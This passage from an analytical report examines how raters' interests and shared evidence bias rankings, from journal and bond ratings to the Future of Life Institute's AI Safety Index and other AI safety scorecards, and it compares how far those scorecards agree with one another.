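The gap of about three points probably overstates the bias. Researchers tend to submit their work to journals they already respect, so their good opinion of a journal may come before their familiarity with it. Also, the lowest point on the familiarity scale meant that the respondent had never heard of the journal. Many of these respondents probably gave a low score because they knew nothing about the journal, more than because they favoured the ones they knew.

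Whatever the cause, this gap makes a journal's average depend on who is on the panel. Suppose two journals are equally good, and each gets 5.27 from its own authors and 2.19 from everyone else. If 30 per cent of the panel has published in the first journal and 10 per cent in the second, their averages are 3.11 and 2.50. An index that only counted how many articles each journal publishes would tend to agree with this panel, because large journals have more authors. Serenko and Bontis limited the problem by inviting up to 50 authors from each journal. A panel that grades AI developers could make a similar mistake if its members knew some companies much better than others.

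A questionnaire can create agreement among its respondents. In *First in, best dressed* (Serenko and Bontis, 2013), 379 researchers rated 25 journals using five versions of a survey, and journals near the top of the list tended to get higher scores. An easy fix is to show each respondent the journals in a different random order, so that the advantage goes to different journals and mostly cancels out in the average.

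### Raters' own journals, disciplines and countries

In *Experts' Judgments of Management Journal Quality*, Peters, Daniels and colleagues tried to separate personal interest from loyalty to a group. They had 168 editorial board members rate 44 management journals, and controlled for each journal's citation record. Raters scored a journal 0.39 points higher if they sat on its board, roughly half a standard deviation on the study's scale, and 0.18 points higher for each article they had published in it. The publication effect was strongest for journals with a poor reputation, where an author has most to gain from a generous rating, but it was still 0.12 points per article for the best journals.

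Raters with ties to the United States also gave higher scores to more American journals. For the most reputable journals, a one-unit rise in American orientation (about one standard deviation) added 0.20 to these raters' scores. For less reputable journals it added only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Other raters treated American and non-American journals about equally. Psychologists and sociologists each favoured the top journals of their own discipline.

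Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain these loyalties, since they were strongest for the journals that everyone in the field knows. But the study didn't measure how well each rater knew each journal. American academics may also sincerely value the kind of research that American journals publish, and an outsider can't easily tell a different idea of quality from bias.

The different loyalties affected the rankings substantially. When Peters and colleagues ranked the journals separately for different disciplines, the ranks of 14 of the 44 differed by 12 places or more. Someone who validated an index of psychological research against a panel of psychologists would therefore have found more agreement than someone who validated the same index against a panel of sociologists.

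### Bond ratings and who pays for them

Bond ratings give the clearest evidence on whether payment influences raters, because two agencies often rate the same bond. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers.

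While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. They rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit, and so had more reason to want a better rating. The rise averaged about 20 per cent of a rating category for the bonds studied, according to Jiang and colleagues, and saved issuers roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout.

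Agreement between the agencies rose because they now had the same conflict of interest. Suppose five bonds deserve scores of 5.0, 4.2, 4.1, 3.3 and 3.2, and Moody's, which charges issuers, adds 0.2 to the third and fifth because their issuers are valuable clients. Each of those two then outranks the bond that should be just above it. If S&P scores all five bonds accurately, its rank correlation with Moody's is 0.80. Once S&P also adds 0.2 to those two bonds, the two agencies agree perfectly, but S&P's rank correlation with the deserved scores falls from 1.00 to 0.80.

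The real study shows only that S&P's earlier ratings were lower, not that they were the accurate ones. Defaults offer a way to check accuracy. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings*, found that companies with a longer relationship with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but didn't default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds. A comparison with other agencies' ratings might have missed the problem if those agencies had equally long relationships with the same companies.

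### Owners and clients of ESG raters

A conflict of interest can influence ratings even when the rated company doesn't pay the rater. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) examines the ratings of KLD, an agency that MSCI had bought. Some companies KLD rated shared a large shareholder with KLD's parent. When a change in the parent's ownership created such a link, KLD later raised the company's rating, while other agencies left theirs unchanged.

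Tang and colleagues found that companies that shared an owner with KLD and began with high ratings went on to perform worse. The effect was larger when the owner held more of KLD. Both findings fit better with owners influencing the ratings than with owners giving KLD better information. The study also found modest evidence that information did pass through these owners, mainly about minor matters. It covers one agency over a fairly short period, so the effect may not be the same elsewhere.

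Shared ownership reduced agreement between raters, whereas issuers' fees increased it. KLD shared owners with some of the companies it rated and the other agencies did not, so its ratings of those companies diverged from theirs. A conflict of interest tends to reduce agreement when only one rater has it, but can increase agreement when all the raters do.

*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) examines ESG ratings after Moody's and S&P each bought an ESG rating business in 2019. Companies that already paid the new owners for credit ratings became indirect clients of the ESG raters. Their ESG ratings then rose by about 17 per cent of a standard deviation, and by more where the credit-rating relationship was closer. The ratings also became less informative about later ESG news, which makes it unlikely that the raters had simply gained better information.

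A bias of this size would barely show up in an ordinary validation study. Suppose that half the companies are clients of one agency, that clients are no better or worse than the others, and that the agency's ratings correlate at 0.54 with another agency's. If the first agency raises all its clients' ratings by 0.17 standard deviations, the correlation falls only to about 0.538. Li and colleagues could detect the bias because they knew which companies were clients and had ratings from before and after the purchases.

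### Knowledge, disclosure and mixed panels

Excluding everyone with a stake often means excluding the people who know most. Bowman and Bastedo point out that universities know their closest competitors best. Universities also compete with these same institutions for places in the rankings. When newspapers obtained the survey forms of several American university leaders, the leaders appeared to have favoured their own institutions. The *Gainesville Sun* reported in 2009 that the president of the University of Florida had given it the same rating as Harvard and had given other universities in the state low ratings.

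Excluding insiders can also leave raters who know less about the items. Peters and colleagues' raters were familiar with only 58 per cent of the journals on average, but the study required them to rate at least 41 of the 44, because people who compile official lists often have to rate journals they don't know. Raters who don't know an item have to guess, and the easiest way to do that is to go by its reputation.

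Whether insiders or outsiders are more accurate can depend on the size of the panel. Suppose every insider grades a company 0.3 points too generously and has an individual error of 0.4, while outsiders have no common bias but an individual error of 0.8. The insiders' average is more accurate with five or fewer raters, and the outsiders' is more accurate with six or more, provided that the outsiders don't all base their grades on the company's reputation.

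*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* cites studies showing that payment affects the level of ratings. It contrasts them with the argument, made by defenders of paid ratings, that raters will stay honest because no single fee is worth losing investors' trust. Agencies haven't reliably lost business by being lenient. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* found that when Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their scales in a way that gave their clients better ratings, both agencies earned larger fees and gained market share. Research summarised by the Review of Finance found that the types of security with the most optimistic ratings also brought the agencies the most revenue at the time.

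When the users of ratings pay for them, raters have less reason to please the companies they rate but more reason to please the users. An investor who already owns a company's bonds, for example, would like it to have a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of an investor client. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating.

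Li and colleagues found similarly, outside the laboratory, that raters inflated clients' ESG ratings less for companies that disclosed more about their ESG performance and for those with more long-term institutional shareholders. They suggest that raters risked being found out. Companies that disclose a lot may also differ from others in other ways, so this is moderate evidence, but it agrees with the research on investor clients. In both cases, the safeguard appears to be that other people can check the rating against facts about the company.

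Neither study tested a different kind of disclosure, in which raters declare their own interests. Peters and colleagues recommend publishing several lists whose makers state their affiliations. Their study gives this recommendation some support by showing that affiliations matter, but it doesn't show that declaring them makes raters fairer or helps readers correct for the bias. A reader who knows that a rater sits on a journal's board still has to guess how much to adjust that rater's score for the journal.

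Mixed panels work best when the members' interests are opposed. In Peters and colleagues' data, psychologists and sociologists favoured different top journals, so a panel with both would cancel some of the bias. Mixing American and non-American raters would help less, because the non-Americans were roughly neutral. A panel with equal numbers of each would only halve the American preference.

Raters' opposed interests also affect how strongly their agreement counts as evidence. Suppose a friendly rater approves 90 per cent of good companies and 60 per cent of bad ones, while a hostile rater approves 40 per cent of good companies and 10 per cent of bad ones. Half the companies are good, and the raters judge independently.

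| Two raters | Shared verdict | How often they reach it | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both friendly | good | 58.5% | 69% |
| Both friendly | bad | 8.5% | 94% |
| One friendly, one hostile | good | 21% | 86% |
| One friendly, one hostile | bad | 21% | 86% |

The two friendly raters agree on 67 per cent of companies, while the opposed pair agree on only 42 per cent. But when the opposed raters both approve a company, they are right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the friendly pair. The hostile rater's approval alone would be right 80 per cent of the time, so it is better evidence here than the joint approval of two friendly raters. A rating organisation that selected its panel for high agreement would choose the friendly pair.

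The hostile rater's approval would be worth less if both raters relied on the same company reports.

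## How AI safety scorecards are made and who grades them

Seven outside reviewers grade AI developers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). They all rely on the same evidence, which FLI's staff compile mostly from what the companies have published. FLI and some of the reviewers also campaign for stricter control of AI. FLI publishes the evidence and describes the index's method in detail, so outsiders can follow the process up to the point where the reviewers choose their grades.

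### From documents to grades

The Summer 2026 index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. FLI chose them mainly for their models' capability, using a public leaderboard from April 2026, and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collected facts on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Share of the total per indicator, if all in a domain counted equally |
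|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2.8% |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a company identifies risks | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very advanced AI | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | 4.2% |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure of system prompts | 1.7% |

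Most of the evidence comes from public documents, such as the reports companies issue with new models, research papers and news stories. FLI also emailed each company a 35-question survey in April, and five of the nine replied. FLI can't verify what companies report about themselves, so it has to assume this is true. It left out some important practices, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

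FLI sent the evidence to the reviewers on 3 June 2026. For each domain they graded, reviewers gave every company a letter from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), guided by short descriptions of the grades. For safety frameworks, a C means a basic framework without clear thresholds or details of governance, and an F means no credible framework. Because these are absolute standards, the panel could have failed every company, whereas MediaRank can only rank its news sources against each other.

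FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. It generally rounds down when converting the result to a letter, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B− starts at 2.7. (OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the scorecard and as a C+ in the text.)

The six domains therefore have equal weight, but within a domain each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. Four companies have no published safety framework, which is an F on the published scale. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F for safety frameworks, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. According to FLI, the reviewers raised those two grades slightly because the companies have dedicated safety teams. The change may be sensible, but readers couldn't have predicted it from the scale. By contrast, anyone with an outlet's signals can use MediaRank's formula to get the same score.

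Equal weights also don't give the domains equal influence on the ranking. The existential safety grades ran only from F to D+, while the governance grades ran from F to B. The governance grades therefore separated the companies more, although FLI singles out existential risk as a pressing need. MediaRank's weights could have the same problem, because a signal that hardly varies between outlets can't affect their order much, whatever its weight.

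### Confidential grades

FLI keeps individual grades confidential, and not every reviewer graded every domain. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the correlation between reviewers' grades, which is required to estimate how reliable their average is with the Spearman-Brown formula. They also can't tell whether a C is the average of seven Cs or of a B and a D.

The reviewers' comments show that they disagreed. On governance, some found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. On risk assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for the breadth of its tests, and one praised Anthropic for testing whether its models scheme and whether they can do AI research. The comments show that the reviewers had different priorities, but not how far apart their grades were.

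If only three reviewers graded a domain, one of them could raise a company's overall score by 1/18 of a point, or about 0.06, by giving it a B instead of a C. This is usually a small effect, but Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

Using different reviewers for different domains also makes the domains harder to compare. FLI reports that existential safety is the industry's weakest domain. The reviewers' comments support this, but its average grade could also be low because its reviewers were stricter or its scale is more demanding. A C for existential safety requires "general preparedness and research focus", which is not obviously equivalent to the basic framework that earns a C elsewhere.

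Confidentiality can protect reviewers from pressure by companies, especially reviewers who work in the same field or want access to the companies' models. FLI could publish the number of graders and the spread of their grades in each domain while keeping most of this protection. Because there are so few reviewers, it would have to leave out details that would let readers guess who gave which grade.

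FLI publishes the grading sheets, so a second panel could grade the same evidence to test the reliability of the grades. But if FLI's staff had missed an important document, both panels would have graded without it.

### The evidence that reviewers share

The grading sheets contain some interpretation as well as facts. On the existential safety sheet, FLI's staff wrote that they had found "no explicit strategy" explaining how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would control or align very advanced AI. The index later reported the panel's finding that these companies had "no explicit safety strategy". The reviewers may well have reached this conclusion independently, since the sheet also summarises the companies' plans and links to them. But they read FLI's conclusion before they graded, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

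The sheets list the companies in the same order in every domain: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. This order has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the final ranking. The most likely reason is that FLI put the best-known developers first and these developers also publish the most about safety. But the order may also have helped the companies near the top, as list order seems to have helped journals in Serenko and Bontis's survey.

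Several organisations that assess AI companies also supplied part of the evidence:

| Supplier | What FLI used |
|---|---|
| SaferAI | Its indicators for safety frameworks and the evidence behind its own ratings |
| AI Lab Watch | Its list of companies' research on technical AI safety |
| Center for AI Safety | Its benchmarks of model behaviour, such as honesty under pressure |
| Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Two benchmarks of model safety |
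| The AI Whistleblower Initiative | Support for research on whistleblowing policies |

FLI's own panel did all the grading, so the index doesn't copy SaferAI's scores, and reviewers could have disagreed with SaferAI about a framework it rated highly. But both organisations' raters looked for the same features in largely the same documents. If SaferAI's staff misread a company's policy, FLI's reviewers could easily have inherited the error.

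We can estimate how much agreement a shared domain could produce on its own. Suppose the six domain scores vary equally across companies and are unrelated to one another, and that an outside rating matches one of them perfectly. If each domain has a variance of s², the variance of their average is s²/6, and the covariance between the average and the matching domain is also s²/6. The correlation is therefore

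(s²/6) / (s × s/√6) = 1/√6 = 0.41.

An outside rating that matched FLI's scores for safety frameworks but was unrelated to its scores in the other five domains would still correlate moderately with the overall index. Real domain scores are related to one another, which would raise the correlation further.

AI Lab Watch's list of research is a more direct input because FLI gives reviewers its count of each company's publications. The list covers work that could help avert large-scale risks from AI and leaves out, for example, papers on models' factual errors. FLI extended it to May 2026 and added five companies. The totals are 46 publications for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, 9 for Meta, 4 for Alibaba Cloud and none for the other four. These counts depend on one researcher's view of what is relevant, which FLI's staff had to apply to the later papers. They also favour companies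 with large research departments.

### FLI's campaigns and its indicators

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) says the index aims "to improve incentives" for companies that might otherwise put profit before safety. FLI also pursues this goal outside the index. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that when FLI released the Winter 2025 edition, its president, Max Tegmark, criticised companies for "lobbying against binding safety standards". In February 2026, FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. FLI therefore has an interest in low grades, because they help make the case for regulation.

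One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that would far surpass humans at nearly all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms that FLI organised the statement. The grading sheet describes it only as an open letter with support from a broad coalition and doesn't mention FLI's role.

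FLI justifies the indicator by arguing that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. That is reasonable to want from a developer, but it is a policy position, and FLI counts it under information sharing. A company could be completely open about its models and still oppose a prohibition. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's had signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed, but none of their leaders had.

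Another indicator in the same domain is whether a company answered FLI's survey. These are two of the domain's ten indicators. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, the pair would make up 1/30 of the overall score, and raising both grades from F to A would add 4/30 of a point, or about 0.13. Only the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud was smaller than that. Z.ai had answered the survey and endorsed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud had done neither, so these indicators could have decided which of them ranked higher.

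The survey matters more as a source of evidence for other domains. Z.ai told FLI that it logs and analyses its staff's use of its models, and FLI lists safeguards for internal use among Z.ai's strengths. Alibaba Cloud may do the same, but FLI found no public plan and had no survey answers from the company. The five companies that replied took the first five of the nine places in the ranking. If replying were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies with good practices probably have more reason to reply, but those that reply also get credit for practices that FLI couldn't otherwise see.

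xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey. Reviewers also criticised it over reports that its model had produced sexual images of children, so the missing survey was not the only possible cause.

Companies' public warnings about AI also affect their grades. One indicator is whether their leaders acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, and reviewers marked Mistral down for dismissing such risks. If FLI is right about the danger, a developer that ignores it is less safe, but someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would say this indicator measures agreement with FLI.

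Mistral, which came last, raised a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly so that customers can add their own safeguards (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). One indicator assesses whether companies prevent users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, and preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the model. But the index also credits open release for giving outside safety researchers full access. Mistral has an obvious interest in this argument, as FLI does in the statement it organised.

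### The reviewers

The Future of Life Institute publishes short biographies of its seven reviewers:

| Reviewer | Main position |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist at Berkeley; directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| David Krueger | Researcher at the University of Montreal; founder of Evitable |
| Tegan Maharaj | Researcher at HEC Montréal |
| Sharon Li | Computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison |
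| Sneha Revanur | President of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation |
| Robert Trager | Directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Yi Zeng | Professor at Renmin University; dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing |

None of the graders works for a company in the index. FLI says it selected them for expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but it doesn't define a conflict in its account of the selection. The term usually means a financial stake, such as shares or consulting fees. In a broader sense, an expert can also have an interest in gaining reputation or promoting a cause.

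By that broader standard, several reviewers do have an interest. Encode exists to campaign for regulation, and it published an open letter with the Future of Life Institute when it was called Encode Justice. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Russell signed the Superintelligence Statement. He then graded companies on whether they had endorsed it. Axios describes the panel as including prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI.

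Concern about AI doesn't by itself put reviewers at odds with the companies. Russell also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warned of human extinction, and the center lists Li and Krueger as signatories. Anthropic's president, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and a co-founder of xAI signed it too. Excluding everyone who is worried would select for the opposite opinion, and people who have studied these risks for years may be worried because of what they have learned.

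Reviewers who think nobody should be building superintelligence may mark every company down for existential safety without changing the ranking. The ranking would change if they were also more generous to companies whose leaders share their fears. Anthropic came first, and its leaders have been among the most consistent in warning about extreme risks. But the reviewers also called its plan for reducing those risks "entirely inadequate" and criticised it for weakening its commitment to pause development, so they weren't just favouring a company that shares their views.

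Some reviewers also have professional links to each other. Krueger and Maharaj both belong to Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In 2024 Krueger was a core member of the centre that Russell directs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Experts Major AI Companies Have Significant Safety Gaps*. Colleagues often disagree, but such links tend to lower the effective number of experts.

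Russell, Krueger, Maharaj and Revanur were already on the first panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Keeping the same reviewers makes editions easier to compare, because a change in grades is less likely to come from a change of graders. But it also means that any agreement between editions comes partly from four reviewers agreeing with their own earlier grades.

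FLI acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments", and says it tries to limit bias by searching for evidence in the same way for every company. It also gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by their lack of the voluntary commitments common in the West. When FLI released the first edition, Tegmark defended the panel by citing its members' "decades of combined experience", but experienced reviewers can still share an error.

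FLI could at least ask its reviewers about their ties to industry, as it asks companies about their ties to evaluators. In the 2026 survey, it asked developers to disclose any financial, governance or commercial ties to the outside evaluators who test their models. The reviewers' biographies list their posts and awards but not their grants, consulting work or shareholdings. Trager's, for example, notes that he advises industry leaders but doesn't name them.

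### Money and ties to developers

FLI relies on donors, not on fees from the companies it grades. Longterm Wiki's unofficial profile, *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, values one 2021 donation from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, at $665.8 million. With that much money, FLI has little need to please AI companies. It also funds AI safety research, which could make academics in the field reluctant to offend it.

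Some of FLI's founders and donors have had stakes in the companies it grades. Co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025) and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave FLI $10 million in 2015.

Nothing suggests that either man influenced the grades. FLI leaves grading to the outside panel, and xAI received an F. But if each edition included a short statement about FLI's donors and founders, readers could look for the kind of pattern that Tang and colleagues found in ESG ratings.

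### SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the transparency index

The other scorecards cover less ground, but their scores are easier to reconstruct.

| | What it grades | Who decides the scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaRank | News sources | A formula | Published |
| FLI's index | Safety practices in general | Seven outside reviewers | Equal for domains, private within them |
| SaferAI | Published safety frameworks | Its own researchers | Published |
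| AI Lab Watch | Practices that bear on extreme risks | One researcher | Published |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | A university-led team | Equal for all indicators |

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. It grades how well a company's framework identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. Its 2025 method gave each of these four parts a quarter of the total. Under analysis, for example, SaferAI checks whether the framework pairs each threshold for dangerous capabilities with a standard that safeguards must meet once a model reaches it. Readers can recalculate the total from the four scores, but they can't reproduce the judgement behind each score. SaferAI promotes this approach to risk management, so a company that adopts its vocabulary may score better than one that manages risk equally well in another way. A company could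 also score well with a framework it doesn't follow.

AI Lab Watch depends on the judgement of Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025. He applies one set of standards to every company, but there is no second grader whose scores could expose a mistake. The weights are public, so a reader who disagrees with his priorities can change the weights and recalculate the ranking.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from. A developer's score is the number of questions it satisfies. For the first edition, in 2023, two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 85 per cent of the answers, compared with roughly half if they had guessed, before settling the rest. FLI's index lacks this kind of evidence about its graders,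 but it is easier to agree on whether a company has published something than on whether its safety strategy is credible. The December 2025 edition kept the 100-point total and revised many of the questions. It still measures disclosure, so a company can score highly by describing poor safety practices in full.

None of these scorecards has an equivalent of MediaRank's 35 outside rankings. FLI's scores are expert opinions, so the index's agreement with its own panel would not validate it. A fair comparison would need other experts who had not seen FLI's grading sheets, and it would be hard to find people who know these companies well and haven't read the index.

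## Whether the published AI safety scores agree with one another

Five companies appear in all four of the main scorecards, and each scorecard ranks Anthropic first and xAI last among the five. Repeating the MediaRank exercise on AI developers therefore gives high correlations. But most of the agreement is about which companies belong at the top.

The scorecards differ in date. FLI's evidence runs to 3 June 2026. For SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. It uses the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy and predates SaferAI's July 2026 update. The overall scores from AI Lab Watch (2025) are from July 2025. Stein-Perlman then changed some category scores by a few points before he stopped maintaining the site that September. Those changes don't affect the companies'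 order, provided the two smallest categories kept their July scores.

Stanford CRFM published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* in December 2025. Stanford's summary gives only some of the 13 scores, and Aigazine lists the others. All 13 average 41, which matches the mean Stanford reports.

| Company | FLI (out of 4.3) | SaferAI (%) | AI Lab Watch (%) | Transparency index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
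| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34 | 27 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33 | 17 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21 | 5 | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | – | – | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16 | 3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | – | 18 |

### The correlations

The p-values below come from exact two-sided permutation tests. All four scorecards rely heavily on the companies' own documents, so the last column lists only what else they share.

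| Pair | Companies in common | ρ | p | Other shared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 | 0.083 | SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one FLI domain |
| FLI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.94 | 0.017 | AI Lab Watch's list of safety research |
| FLI and transparency index | 8 | 0.79 | 0.028 | Two benchmarks from the same Stanford centre |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.81 | 0.072 | None known |
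| SaferAI and transparency index | 6 | 0.54 | 0.30 | None known |
| AI Lab Watch and transparency index | 6 | 0.83 | 0.058 | None known |

FLI's three correlations average 0.88, compared with 0.57 for MediaRank, but they are based on only five, six and eight companies. With so few companies, the choice of significance test also matters. The approximation that Ye and Skiena appear to have used gives p = 0.037 for the FLI–SaferAI comparison, which looks significant, but the exact value is 0.083.

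FLI's scores agree best with those of the two scorecards that supplied some of its evidence, which could be a sign of shared-method agreement. The comparison is fairer when limited to the five companies that all four scorecards cover, and there FLI's correlation with each of the other three is 0.90. AI Lab Watch and the transparency index rank these five companies in the same order. Using evidence from two of the scorecards therefore doesn't seem to have raised FLI's agreement with them much, but five companies are too few to rule out a moderate effect. This comparison also can't detect errors that all four scorecards took from the companies' documents.

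SaferAI is the only one of the four to place Meta above Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that they credited only explicit commitments, and that Meta's framework describes its risk modelling in more detail while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". FLI's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks but gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, which is some evidence that they made their own judgements.

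Four of FLI's nine companies are missing from SaferAI's study because they had published no framework. If we count them as tied for last place, the comparison covers all nine companies and gives ρ = 0.85 (p = 0.006). This result is much stronger statistically but adds little, because it mostly reflects that companies without a framework also do badly on FLI's index.

### The order below the top three

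FLI and the transparency index place the same three companies at the top of the eight they both cover. Their rankings of those eight have a ρ of 0.79, but two rankings with the same top three companies and an otherwise random order would average 0.71. Among the other five companies, ρ is 0.20.

DeepSeek accounts for most of this disagreement. It ranks fourth of the eight on transparency but seventh on FLI's index. Stanford CRFM found that companies releasing their models openly, as DeepSeek does, were more transparent on average than those that didn't. Mistral, which also releases models openly, complains that FLI penalises open release. But Mistral scored only 18 on transparency, so its poor result at FLI can't be due entirely to a prejudice against openness.

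FLI's index agrees no better with its own previous edition. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) graded eight of the same nine companies:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
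| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The correlation between the two editions is 0.79, the same as with the transparency index, but it is only 0.10 outside the top three. Six of the seven Summer reviewers had also graded the Winter edition, so a change of panel is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

Some of the movement was probably real. FLI had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and reviewers criticised xAI's recent record. But the five lower companies were within 0.19 points of each other in Winter, so small errors could easily change their order. By Summer they were spread over 0.85 points. A year earlier, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had the same top three, with xAI fourth and Meta fifth.

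The Winter edition agrees less well than the Summer edition with all three other scorecards, even though its evidence ends on 8 November 2025, closer to their dates. Its correlations are 0.70 with SaferAI, 0.89 with AI Lab Watch and 0.71 with the transparency index. Agreement fell mainly because the Winter edition placed xAI above Meta. Old data in the other scorecards therefore does not explain their limited agreement with the Summer index.

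The transparency index has been even less stable. Of the six companies it scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI held the first two places in 2023 and the last two in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Anthropic and AI21 Labs moved from the lower half to the top two places. Stanford had revised the indicators and made several stricter, so part of the reversal comes from measuring something different. Anyone validating another scorecard against this index could get quite different correlations depending on the year they use.

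### Companies that answered the survey

The five companies that answered FLI's survey hold the top five places in its ranking. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126.

FLI's direct credit for answering explains little of this, because it could have changed only the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. If those two were reversed, the respondents would hold the first four places and the sixth. Two of the 126 possible sets of five companies do at least that well, so a set picked at random would still have only a 1 in 63 chance of doing so.

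One reading is that the index rewards disclosure. Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice.

On the other reading, disclosure is part of safety, because outsiders can't check a secret safeguard or hold a company to a secret promise. Stelling and colleagues take roughly this view. They accept that a company with good internal practices may score below one with weaker practices and better documentation, but they chose criteria they think companies ought to document publicly.

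The other scorecards support a version of the second reading. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch gave no credit for answering FLI's survey, yet among the companies they share with FLI, both rank every respondent above every non-respondent. The transparency index shows the same split, except that DeepSeek scored one point more than Meta. The companies that answered are evidently more open or better in general, and didn't simply gain from cooperating with FLI.

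The transparency index's team asked companies to report on themselves. The seven that did averaged 54 points, while the six for which the team had to gather the information averaged 25. If reporting were unrelated to rank, the reporting companies would have about a 1 in 90 chance of doing this well. Anthropic didn't submit a report but still scored highest among the eight companies that FLI also grades, so a company can score well without reporting if it already publishes enough.

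Answering FLI's survey doesn't guarantee a company a better grade. Sixteen of the survey's 35 questions concern whistleblowing, which FLI grades under governance. Yet Z.ai answered the survey and got an F for governance, while Alibaba Cloud didn't answer and got a D−.

The current harms domain depends less on what companies say about themselves, because four of its nine indicators are benchmark results. Respondents do better there too, but less consistently, since Alibaba Cloud matches Z.ai and beats Meta. Five of the 126 possible sets of companies would do as well as the respondents, so a set picked at random would have about a 1 in 25 chance of doing so. This suggests that more open companies do somewhat better on tests, and that FLI's other domains exaggerate the difference.

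### The six domains

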